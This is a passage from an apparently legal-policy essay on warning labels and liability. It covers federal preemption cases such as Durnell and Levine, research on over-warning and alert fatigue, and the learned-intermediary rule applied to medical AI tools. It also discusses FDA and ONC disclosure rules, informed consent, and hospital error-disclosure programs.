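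The Court extended this reasoning to pesticides on June 25, 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after about 20 years of using Roundup, a weedkiller whose label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly found that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. A Missouri jury awarded Durnell $1.25 million for failure to warn.

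The Court held, by seven votes to two, that federal pesticide law preempted Durnell's claim. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, explains that Monsanto had to use the approved label and couldn't change it without EPA's permission. A duty to add a cancer warning was therefore "in addition to" the federal requirement. Durnell had argued that Missouri and federal law both simply require adequate warnings. The majority found that this argument compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality", according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026).

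Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought that approval was only EPA's judgment that a label met the federal standard, and that this judgment could be wrong. According to Texas A&M AgriLife, she pointed out that EPA had once approved a Roundup label with no warning that the product could leak, and later fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded product even though Monsanto had used the approved label. She added that Monsanto could have applied to EPA for a cancer warning.

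Lawyers disagree about how far *Durnell* reaches. The law firm Dechert expects it to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which have similar preemption clauses. In *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Michael Herz reads it narrowly, as a decision about one provision of one statute and not a general principle that a federal finding of safety prevents states from imposing liability. Both readings leave *Levine* intact, because federal law has no such clause for prescription drugs. Herz also notes that Durnell's fellow plaintiffs can still pursue theories other than failure to warn.

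| Case | Who could have changed the wording | Could the injured person sue over it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* (1996) | The maker | Yes |
| *Riegel* (2008) | FDA, though the maker could strengthen a warning alone | No |
| *Levine* (2009) | The maker | Yes |
| *Mensing* (2011) | The brand-name maker or FDA | No |
| *Bartlett* (2013) | The brand-name maker or FDA | No |
| *Albrecht* (2019) | The maker, unless FDA would have refused | Yes, unless the maker proves the refusal |
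| *Durnell* (2026) | EPA, if the maker applied | No |

Liability mostly fell on manufacturers that could change the wording without permission, but *Riegel* is the exception. FDA's "changes being effected" rule covers approved devices as well as drugs, so a device maker that learns of a new danger can usually strengthen its warning, as Wyeth could. Federal law doesn't require this, however, and lower courts have generally treated a state duty to do it as an additional requirement, so the maker of an approved device isn't exposed to lawsuits the way Wyeth was.

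In *Mensing* and *Durnell*, the companies could have asked a regulator for a better warning, but they were not liable to patients or users for failing to do so. The *Durnell* majority relied instead on the duty to report new safety information to EPA and on EPA's ability to act on it. These safeguards protect users only if companies report fully and the agency responds.

### How many warnings a label contains

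In the best-known count of warnings, Jon Duke and colleagues (2011) used software to extract every adverse event listed on 5,602 drug labels that were on a federal website on one day in December 2009. Psychiatric News reports that the median label listed 49 different events, the average was about 70, and one label listed 525. At five seconds per event, a doctor would need about 44 minutes to read that label's list.

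Labels listed more adverse events for newer drugs than for older ones, and more for the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs than for the rest. Duke and colleagues concluded that the FDA's 2006 guidelines, which discouraged exhaustive lists, didn't appear to have reduced over-warning. Their survey covered a single point in time only a few years after the guidelines, so it couldn't show whether labels would have been even longer without them.

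*Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* (2019) analyzed 1,164 labels and found boxed warnings on 31.5% and warnings and precautions sections on more than 98%. Across all the labels, boxed warnings used 460 standard medical terms for reactions, while the adverse reaction sections used 2,961. Boxed warnings still cover only a small share of risks, but a box is less distinctive when nearly a third of drugs have one.

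Generic drug labels often differ from the brand's, although FDA requires them to match. A 2012 study covered 9,105 labels and 1,040 drugs with more than one manufacturer. Pharmacy Times' *Generic Drug Labels Frequently Differ from Branded Equivalents* (2013) reports that for 68% of those drugs, the adverse reactions on a generic label differed from the brand's. GaBI Online's *Brand-name and generics labels don't match* adds that most differences were small, but that some labels were out of date and one described the wrong drug. The study appeared a year after *Mensing* and had no earlier count for comparison, so it can't show whether removing the threat of lawsuits made generic makers less careful.

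### How doctors and patients respond

Research on the pop-up alerts in prescribing software suggests that doctors struggle to pick out the warnings that matter, so long lists can do harm. Thomas Isaac and colleagues (2009) examined about 233,000 alerts shown to 2,872 clinicians, who accepted only 9% of the alerts about drug interactions. Many of the rejections were probably sensible, because the software warned about combinations that doctors often use safely, as some do with Paxlovid and verapamil.

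Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring the dilution that Judge Williams described in *Cotton*. Among the primary care clinicians they studied, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Visits with many reminders probably involved sicker patients and busier doctors, which may explain part of the drop.

Sorting alerts by severity seems to help. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information on drug interactions. One displayed all its alerts the same way, and the other sorted them into tiers. Doctors accepted 10% of alerts at the first hospital and 29% at the second. For the most dangerous combinations, the figures were 34% and 100%, but the second hospital's software blocked those orders. The 100% therefore reflects the block, which is closer to a safer design than to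 a better warning.

A prominent warning can also change behavior too much. In 2004, the FDA ordered a boxed warning on antidepressants for children and adolescents. In pooled trials, about 4% of young patients on the drugs had shown suicidal thinking or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo, and none had died by suicide. The FDA extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) tracked millions of patients in 11 US health plans. Relative to earlier trends, antidepressant use among adolescents fell by about 31% after the first warnings, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. The study found no change in deaths by suicide. Lu and colleagues treated the poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts and suspected that depression was going untreated. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other national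 data showed no similar rise.

Stephen Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed later research and concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and were followed by more suicide deaths among young people. None of the studies was randomized, because the warnings applied nationwide, and much else changed for teenagers in those years. The fall in prescriptions is much better established than any effect on suicide.

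### What liability caused and what regulation caused

Henderson and Twerski's critique of failure-to-warn law implies that lawsuits are to blame for the long lists, and some people in the field hold that view. Dr. Staffa, a speaker quoted by the National Academies, connected lists of theoretical drug interactions with a fear of being "held liable for missing something down the road". *Supreme Court Amicus Brief Regarding Wyeth v. Diana Levine* argues that FDA already regulates drugs too strictly and that lawsuits, which consider only one side of the question, add to the distortion.

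Comparing countries is one way to check whether American lawsuits lengthen drug labels. Kesselheim, Franklin and colleagues (2013), in *Speaking the same language?*, counted the adverse reactions on the labels of 20 top-selling drugs in four countries. British labels listed 15% fewer than American ones and Australian labels 21% fewer, as one would expect if lawsuits had that effect. But Canadian labels listed 50% more than American ones, even though Canadian courts award much less for pain and suffering. Because the drugs were the same, differences in regulators' rules or companies' practices must account for Canada's longer lists.

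FDA's rules would produce long lists even without lawsuits, because they require companies to list reactions on fairly weak evidence and make warnings harder to remove than to add. The pattern in Duke's data fits either explanation. Popular drugs attract more lawsuits, but they also have more users to report side effects, and newer drugs may have gone through larger trials.

Liability probably matters most where the rules leave a company some choice, such as whether to use the "changes being effected" route for a doubtful risk. Since *Riegel* in 2008, makers of approved devices have had little to fear from warning claims, while makers of brand-name drugs have remained exposed. A possible test is whether drug makers have since added more weakly supported warnings than device makers, as they should have if lawsuits drive over-warning.

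### AI systems without an approved label

No US agency approves what a general-purpose chatbot's developer writes about its errors. Some medical AI software is an FDA-regulated device, and whether *Lohr* or *Riegel* applies to it depends on how FDA let it onto the market. Developers of other AI products can strengthen their own warnings, as Wyeth could, and have even more freedom to do so. They can rewrite even the most prominent warnings in minutes, so they can't argue that federal law prevented them from making a change. Congress could still preempt state claims by statute.

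Like a generic drug maker, a company that builds an app on another developer's model sells something it didn't design and may not fully understand. But it can show users any warning it chooses, so the reasoning in *Mensing* wouldn't protect it. The analogy is closer for models whose weights anyone can download and run, because the original developer writes the model card and others may copy it unchanged. A plaintiff in California could cite *T.H. v. Novartis* to argue that the developer is responsible for what the card left out, though this argument is untested for AI.

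AI developers also lack evidence thresholds like the FDA's. A drug maker can defend leaving out a speculative risk by pointing to an FDA rule that discourages listing it. A similar standard for AI could require developers to list a weakness when tests show it and include a comparison, such as "wrong on 20% of 500 drug-interaction questions, compared with 2% for a free interaction checker".

Drug labels are a poor model for deciding when to remove a chatbot's warnings, because a drug's chemistry doesn't change but a chatbot's weaknesses change with its updates. A drug risk found in 1995 is normally still there, whereas old warnings about a chatbot can become outdated. The FDA requires the Highlights section of a drug label to list major recent changes to the label for at least a year, but a chatbot may go through several versions in that time. A developer would need to drop each warning once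 new tests show the problem is gone.

The developer can delete a warning without anyone's approval, but it may hesitate because plaintiffs could use the deletion against it in court. The Raines are already doing this with OpenAI's removal of a rule about suicide. If plaintiffs can present any deleted warning as evidence of carelessness, developers will keep old warnings, which will accumulate as they have on drug labels. A dated record of the test that justified the deletion would be a good defense, provided judges give it weight.

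The studies of prescribing alerts support flagging a few doubtful answers rather than attaching a notice to every answer. They also suggest that flags work best in tiers, with the strongest intervention kept for the most dangerous errors. When an error would be that dangerous, a chatbot could withhold its answer, much as the second hospital's software refused the order.

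## The learned-intermediary rule: warning the professional instead of the patient

Prescription drug labels are written for doctors rather than patients. Under the learned-intermediary rule, which courts in nearly every US state accept, a drug's maker fulfills its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. If the rule also covers AI tools that doctors use, it will affect how much developers disclose and to whom.

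### The polio vaccine cases

In May 1970, a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine. The supplier, Wyeth, had packed a leaflet about the vaccine's dangers with every vial. The nurse had read the leaflet, but the clinic's nurses didn't pass its warnings on to parents. About two weeks later, Anita fell ill with polio, which left her paralyzed from the waist down. A jury found that the live virus in the vaccine had caused her polio and awarded $200,000.

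Wyeth argued on appeal that it had warned the state health department and owed the parents nothing more. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, accepted the general rule behind that argument, which is that the maker of a prescription drug can warn the doctor instead of the patient. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently. A doctor who knows both the drug and the patient can weigh the benefits against the dangers and make "an individualized medical judgment". Makers of over-the-counter drugs must warn buyers directly because no doctor makes that judgment for the buyer.

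Wyeth lost anyway, because no doctor had judged whether Anita in particular should get the vaccine. The court followed the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), in which a man said he had caught polio from vaccine that a pharmacist gave him during a mass immunization program. If nobody makes an individual judgment, the maker must warn the patient or ensure that someone else gives the warning. Wyeth argued that it hadn't known how the Texas clinic would give out the vaccine. But its own expert witness had testified that most people received it in mass programs or county clinics, and the Fifth Circuit held that a drug maker is expected to know such things about its industry.

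Section 6(d) of the 1998 Restatement follows the same pattern. The maker must warn the health care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient if it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers won't be in that position.

*The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (Girod, 2007) lists other exceptions that courts have made, for birth control and, in a single case, for advertising aimed at patients. In that case, *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's supreme court held that a company that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women couldn't claim that only their doctors needed the warnings. Other states have been slow to adopt the advertising exception, and Texas's supreme court declined to do so in 2012. Critics of the whole rule told courts that it belonged to a time when doctors decided and patients obeyed. Girod defended the rule as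 the most effective way to get good warnings to patients.

### Proving that a warning to the doctor would have mattered

A maker that fails to warn the doctor may still win if the warning would have changed nothing. Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression after at least nine drugs had failed. She said the treatment caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had never told her doctor of those risks. Her doctor's testimony indicated that he would have recommended the treatment even with a warning, so a federal trial judge ruled for Somatics.

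In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a patient can also prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. The court rejected Himes's argument that a maker that fails to warn the doctor must warn the patient directly.

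Under the test Somatics wanted, a company could safely omit a risk if it expected doctors to keep prescribing. In California, a company now also has to consider what patients would have done. The court noted that other states' rules may differ, and it left open whether a claim fails if the doctor would never have read the warning.

The ruling may help patients less when the product is software, because few doctors discuss their software with patients in enough detail to mention its weaknesses. Himes could say she would have refused the treatment. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty drug-interaction checker would have to show that the doctor would have mentioned the software's weakness, and that a prudent patient would then have refused the prescription or asked for a second check.

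### What a doctor can do with an error rate

A maker that writes for experts can include information that would confuse or frighten other readers. Suppose a hospital uses software to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Of 1,000 prescriptions that contain such a combination, 100 are for patients with severe kidney disease. The software misses 15% of the dangerous combinations in kidney patients and 2% in other patients, or 33 in all. Kidney patients account for a tenth of all prescriptions, and doctors have time to recheck that many.

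| What the developer tells doctors | What doctors recheck | Missed combinations they catch | Combinations that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software can make mistakes | A random tenth | About 3 | About 30 |
| It misses 3.3% overall | A random tenth | About 3 | About 30 |
| It misses 2% in most patients and 15% in kidney patients | All kidney patients' prescriptions | 15 | 18 |

The figures by patient group let doctors catch five times as many errors with the same effort. A kidney patient who read the 15% figure could do much less with it, and might stop taking a safe drug. If the developer discloses that nobody has tested the software on children, doctors can also check children's prescriptions by hand.

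The rule also encourages this kind of detail because, according to the California Supreme Court, a maker needn't warn doctors of risks that the medical community already knows. Most doctors presumably know that language models sometimes invent references, so reminding them gives a developer little extra protection. Doctors don't already know the miss rate for kidney patients, so leaving it out could make the developer liable. But a maker also needn't warn of speculative risks, so the duty is weaker for open questions than for measured errors.

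### Where disclosure stops

Once the maker has adequately warned the doctor, it has no duty to warn the patient. If the doctor forgets or withholds the warning, the patient may have a malpractice claim against the doctor but can't sue the maker for failure to warn. A developer therefore gains nothing under this rule from a notice that patients can understand, and it might lose business if a frank notice led patients to question the hospital's software.

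The developer may also have little reason to ensure that doctors notice the warning. Suppose it prints the 15% figure deep in a manual, and one doctor in five acts on it. Doctors catch 3 of the 15 errors and miss 12. If the figure instead appears on screen whenever a doctor prescribes for a kidney patient, four in five act on it, and doctors miss only 3. If a court considers the manual adequate, the developer pays for none of the resulting injuries either way. If the court considers a buried warning inadequate, the developer may have to pay for injuries from the 12 missed errors. The rule gives developers a good incentive to be candid only if judges ask whether a busy doctor would have seen the warning in time to use it.

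### AI behind the clinician and AI advising patients

Etkin and Joralemon apply the rule to two ways in which AI affects prescribing. In the first, AI software in the health record flags drug interactions or suggests doses, and the clinician decides what to do. If the software fails to flag the interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil, a doctor still makes the prescribing decision. Etkin and Joralemon write that the rule "may still shield" the developer from failure-to-warn claims. This protection is uncertain because courts developed the rule for products that doctors prescribe, and doctors don't prescribe the hospital's software to patients.

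In the second pathway, a patient asks a chatbot whether the two drugs are safe together and acts on the reply. No clinician sees the answer, so the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies, and the developer owes the patient a duty to warn. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or something else will govern these claims. There are many potential plaintiffs, since about one US adult in three had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a 2026 poll they cite. They also cite a study in which evaluators judged that more than a fifth of a set of risky chatbot answers about commonly prescribed drugs could cause severe harm or death if followed.

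A developer might try to add a doctor to the second pathway by telling users to consult one. The reasoning in *Reyes* makes this a weak defense. Wyeth had to warn parents because it should have known that no doctor would weigh the risk, and a chatbot developer can easily learn that many users act on answers without asking anyone. Telling users to see a doctor doesn't create a learned intermediary, though it is still a warning, and a court could find it adequate.

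Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes from the defense side, is also cautious about such notices. She discusses a health feature that an AI company introduced in 2026 to review users' medical records and answer questions about symptoms and medications. The company describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Lanphear expects plaintiffs to argue that the design encourages the use the notice warns against. If the chatbot's replies contradict the notice, they may argue that the company has in effect withdrawn it. She thinks causation may be the developer's best defense, since users have existing illnesses and other sources of information.

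Many developers sell the same model to hospitals and to the public. To keep the learned-intermediary defense for hospital use, such a developer should warn hospitals exactly where the model fails. But if a chatbot user sued, the user's lawyers could contrast the hospital warning with a vague public notice. The developer could avoid this contrast by also warning the public, in simpler language, or by telling hospitals less. Warning the public seems safer if plaintiffs are likely to get the hospital warning in discovery anyway.

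AI may also weaken the rule for drug makers. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* suggests that AI could become an intermediary between drug makers and patients. Etkin and Joralemon mention a Utah pilot in which a platform called Doctronic can renew certain prescriptions. If no doctor weighs the risks again at renewal, a patient could cite *Reyes* and argue that the drug's maker should have warned patients directly about dangers that grow with long use.

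### Can a doctor check an opaque system?

The learned-intermediary rule protects developers on the assumption that doctors add their own judgment. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, doubts that courts should assume this about AI. She argues that if judges rely on FDA oversight and doctors' expertise, more injured patients will go without compensation, even though FDA's approach may not make injuries much less likely.

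Tschider's earlier article, *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), describes how a human reviewer can shield the company that built the system from legal liability. She writes that companies expect reviewers to step in when AI malfunctions, but usually don't tell them the range of ways it can malfunction. People also tend to trust automated advice too much (automation bias).

The rule's main assumption is that a doctor can judge a risk to a particular patient better than the manufacturer can. In *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a theoretical article that gives special attention to pediatrics, Xu (2026) argues that generative AI reverses this assumption. A doctor working under time pressure, in Xu's view, is less able than the developer to detect a plausible but invented chain of evidence in a language model's output.

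In the article's main hypothetical, an 82-year-old patient weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7, a sign of weak kidneys. The hospital's model recommends 5 mg of apixaban, a blood thinner, twice a day. Its output cites made-up guideline language to support the claim that the patient doesn't qualify for a lower dose. The drug's label recommends 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: being at least 80, weighing no more than 60 kg, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5. This patient meets all three. The doctor approves the 5 mg dose, and the patient has a severe hemorrhage.

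The hypothetical shows how a fluent explanation can mislead, but the doctor could have caught the error in a minute or two by checking the three numbers in the record against the criteria on the label. Xu's pediatric example, a gentamicin overdose for an infant backed by an invented dosing table, is similar. The stronger complaint is that a tool saves little time if the doctor must verify every answer, and a doctor who verifies only some answers needs to know which ones to check.

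The best reply to the objection is that doctors have never needed to understand how a product works to use it responsibly. They prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, relying on trial results in similar patients. On this view, published error rates matter more when a system is opaque, because doctors can't judge its reliability by inspecting it. Hospitals can also test the system on their own patients, although *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of the work of ensuring safe use still falls to the individual provider.

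This reply is convincing when the doctor has another way to check an answer, as with drug doses and interactions. It is much weaker when the doctor has no other way to check, or no time to do so. For example, a model might predict from hundreds of measurements that a patient will deteriorate overnight. A doctor who knows the model's average accuracy may still have no basis for overruling that prediction. The doctor's approval then adds little protection, and the patient's position is close to Anita Reyes's.

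Patients could use the knowledge test from *Reyes*. Xu imagines a triage chatbot whose "low-risk" ratings clinicians accept 99% of the time. A developer that sees such figures arguably has reason to know that clinicians aren't exercising judgment. But clinicians might also accept 99% of the ratings because the ratings are good. A hospital could check by inserting some deliberately wrong recommendations in a simulation and counting how many the clinicians catch. The result would show whether the tool needs better warnings, though the developer may not want a bad result on record.

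### FDA's guidance on decision software

Federal device law depends on the same assumption about doctors. Congress has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA therefore divides such advisory software into "device" and "non-device" products.

Software must meet four conditions to be exempt from regulation. It can't analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health care professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

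FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains how a developer can meet the fourth condition. FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language:

- whom the software is for, and what information it needs;
- how it works in general terms, and what data it relies on;
- how it performed in validation studies, including groups of patients for whom performance was untested or highly variable;
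- what is unknown about the particular patient, such as a missing test result.

FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the facts most relevant to the decision first. These recommendations nearly define good uncertainty disclosure, and following them helps keep a developer's software outside device regulation. FDA lists drug-interaction alerts based on current labels as an example of software that can be exempt.

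Xu argues that generative models fail the fourth condition. Their recommendations come from a calculation that no clinician can inspect, and any explanation they give is just more output. Their citations may be invented, or real but irrelevant. They also tend to present a single confident answer without showing the uncertainty behind it. But FDA asks for the sources, inputs and test results behind a recommendation, in terms the clinician can understand, not for a view inside the model. A model could plausibly meet that standard if it linked each dose to the right passage of the label, but not if it invented guideline language.

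FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the clinician probably wouldn't have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation before acting, and automation bias grows worse under pressure. According to National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the language that had made urgency an automatic bar under the third condition, but FDA still considers urgency under the fourth.

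The exemption has two weaknesses as an incentive for candor. FDA doesn't review the developer's disclosures before sale, since the software isn't a device. The guidance also addresses what clinicians could review, which may be more than they actually review. A developer that uses the exemption can't claim the protection from state lawsuits that full FDA approval brings.

The FDA considers software that advises patients a medical device, although it chooses not to regulate some low-risk products. Whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends largely on whether its maker intends it for medical use, which is one reason for the disclaimers that Lanphear discusses. This may discourage candor, because a developer that publishes its chatbot's error rate on drug questions looks more as if it expects patients to ask them.

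### Model information in health records

Federal health-record rules went further than FDA's guidance by requiring disclosure to clinicians. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the record software that hospitals use. Healthcare Dive reported that a rule ONC finalized in December 2023 required certified software with predictive tools to let users see information about those tools, including known risks and inappropriate uses.

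The requirement took effect in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that it covered 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, the population it was meant for, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how its developer would monitor it. A doctor who received a sepsis alert could therefore find out whether the developer had tested the tool on similar patients.

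As of early December 2026, ONC is ending the requirement, which is in its last weeks. On October 26, ONC finalized a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC significantly scaled back the overhaul it had proposed in December 2025. But the final rule still removes what the agency calls AI "model cards," according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, with a few provisions following on January 1, 2027.

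Developers can still provide the same information, and the learned-intermediary rule gives them a reason to, because it protects only developers that can show they warned clinicians. Hospitals can also demand the information in their contracts. But a small clinic has less bargaining power than a large hospital system, and without a standard list, a developer can publish its favorable results and leave out the patient groups it never tested. Patients also lose a simple argument, that the developer left out something the federal rules required it to disclose.

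### Lawyers, engineers and programmers

Other professionals use AI on behalf of people who never see the developer's documentation. The learned-intermediary rule covers prescription drugs and many medical devices, but suppliers of other products can use a related defense, the "sophisticated intermediary" doctrine, which *Himes* mentions as distinct. The main California case is *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which concerned asbestos. Under *Webb*, a supplier satisfies its duty to warn others if it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn them, and either warned the buyer or knew that the buyer was aware of the danger.

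The second condition makes this defense harder to use. A drug maker that has warned a doctor doesn't have to prove that it could trust the doctor to pass the warning on. An AI developer relying on *Webb* would need evidence that it could trust its customers to do the same, which gives it a reason to find out whether they read its warnings.

The defense probably fits engineers best. Suppose a structural engineer uses AI to size the beams of a footbridge, and the developer has told engineering firms that the system often errs on unusual loads. The developer can't warn everyone who will cross the bridge, but the engineer is licensed and can repeat the calculation with other software. A more detailed warning from the developer makes that check more useful.

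The defense will seldom matter when the professional is a lawyer. A client whose lawyer files a brief with invented cases usually loses money or a claim, and product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. The client would sue the lawyer instead. Lawyers can also look up every case a model cites, so it is hard to argue that the model's opacity prevented them from checking.

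Programmers are the hardest group to treat as intermediaries. They need no license, and a single mistake they accept from a coding assistant can reach millions of people whom they have not assessed individually. AI agents can also write more code than anyone can review closely. An AI developer that markets an agent as able to work unsupervised would struggle to argue that it relied on a programmer to catch the errors. The proposed RISE Act would give AI developers statutory protection when professionals use their systems, so its protection for coding tools would depend on whether programmers counted as professionals.

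## Professional malpractice: holding advice to a standard of care

A patient injured by a doctor who relied on faulty AI will usually sue the doctor for malpractice. The jury then compares the doctor's decision about that one patient with what a competent colleague would have done, whereas in a product case it would compare the product with a safer design or a better label.

### When a wrong answer is still competent

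Suppose two patients take Paxlovid with verapamil, and both collapse and suffer the same injuries. One patient's doctor had lowered the verapamil dose, arranged blood pressure checks and explained which symptoms to report. The other patient's doctor never looked at the medication list, and only that doctor is likely to be liable. Expert witnesses tell the jury what competent practice requires. If competent doctors disagree, most courts accept an approach that a respectable minority of the profession follows.

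Jurors may expect more of a professional than the rule requires. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it.

The test is competent conduct, which can include admitting doubt. A pharmacist who hears "Is Paxlovid safe for me?" should ask what else the person takes. A doctor converting a spinal dose of baclofen to an oral one should recognize that no established ratio exists and consult a specialist. But vague caution doesn't meet the standard. A doctor who knows that Paxlovid interacts with verapamil and says only that all drugs have side effects has left out what the patient needs to know.

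### Informed consent

Doctors also have to tell patients about the risks of a treatment before the patients agree to it. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In 1959, William Spence, a surgeon in Washington, operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain, without mentioning the roughly 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and became paralyzed within hours. The trial judge ruled for the defendants, but the federal appeals court ruled that a jury should hear the case.

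The *Canterbury* court asked whether a risk was material, meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it important in deciding whether to have the treatment. Earlier courts had usually asked what doctors customarily told their patients. Materiality depends on the harm's likelihood and severity, so a 1% risk of paralysis can be material even when a 1% risk of a headache isn't. The patient must also show that a prudent person who knew of the risk would have refused the treatment. About half the states now use a version of the *Canterbury* test, and most of the others still look to professional custom.

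The material-risk test discourages the long lists found on drug labels because it ties disclosure to a decision the listener is about to make. A doctor must mention any reaction that might change the patient's mind, but doesn't have to recite all 500 possible reactions.

It is less clear whether doctors must tell patients about the weaknesses of the software used in their care. Courts have mostly applied informed consent to the risks of treatments, not to the tools doctors use to choose them. A drug-interaction checker might, for example, miss 15% of dangerous combinations in kidney patients. A patient has little reason to care about that figure if the doctor rechecks those prescriptions by hand, but has a much better argument that it was material if nobody does.

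Claims data suggest that explaining risks beforehand protects doctors. CRICO (2026), which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, reports that communication failures usually involve known risks and decisions that staff explained badly, not unexpected events. These failures can lead to a claim even when the care was defensible.

### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Lawyers and insurers long advised doctors to say little after an error. In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System instead began to investigate injuries, tell patients what it found, and offer compensation if it was at fault. When it found no error, it explained why and, if necessary, defended itself in court.

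*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from before and after the program began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000, and total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the health system's revenue.

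The program may not have caused all of this. The study had no comparison hospitals, and in its later years malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The health system also employed its doctors, owned its insurer, and usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors had less to fear from admitting a mistake. Kachalia and colleagues conclude only that a hospital can adopt such a program without increasing its claims and costs. That finding still mattered because an earlier simulation had predicted that disclosure might raise costs.

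Later evaluations of these communication-and-resolution programs are mostly favorable, though the effects vary.

- In Massachusetts, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that 91% of the events handled by such programs didn't qualify for compensation. The median payment for those that did was $75,000, and only 5% of all events led to claims or lawsuits.
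- Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared four Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals that had no program. Trends in new claims and defense costs improved at some of the four and worsened at none.
- At Erlanger, a five-hospital system in Tennessee, claims fell by 66% and defense costs by 51%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds*. Erlanger's doctors weren't its employees and bought their own insurance, so Michigan's unusual structure can't be essential.

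Researchers dispute some of this evidence. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims*, LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz allege three major methodological errors in the 2018 Massachusetts article. LeCraw also co-wrote the more favorable Erlanger study. In *Medical apology laws don’t reduce malpractice lawsuits*, Lesaca (2026) describes a 2026 review that found lower or unchanged costs across programs but little evidence about their effects on patients or safety.

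### Apology laws

Many states tried to encourage candor by keeping apologies out of evidence. By 2020, 39 states had such laws (Fields, Mello and Kachalia, 2020, *Apology laws and malpractice liability*). Most protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened." A minority also cover explanations or admissions of fault, such as "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong medication."

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *Sorry Is Never Enough*, examined eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. Apology laws, which stop a jury from hearing a doctor's apology, made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For the others, average payments rose, and claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits (Advisory Board, 2019). The article's explanation is that surgical patients often already suspect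 an error, while other patients may learn of it from the apology and can then look for other evidence.

An earlier analysis by Ho and Liu found that payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But the national database they used contains only cases in which someone paid, so it can't show whether the laws led more patients to sue and lose.

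Apologies may affect the decision to sue less than the injury does. Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*, asked 1,115 people in two experiments to imagine that a parent had received poor medical care. Some scenarios included an apology that expressed remorse, accepted responsibility or offered to repair the harm. None of the three significantly changed participants' intention to sue, whereas physical and emotional harm strongly predicted it. Each apology was one written sentence from a stranger, so the experiments can't rule out an effect from a sincere conversation.

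### Why the results differ

The hospital programs gave patients an explanation and, if the hospital was at fault, money, while the apology laws only changed what a jury could hear. The hospitals also chose to adopt their programs, which probably made their staff more committed than doctors in states that passed apology laws.

An invented example shows why the offer matters. A hospital's errors injure 100 patients, and each lawsuit costs it $400,000.

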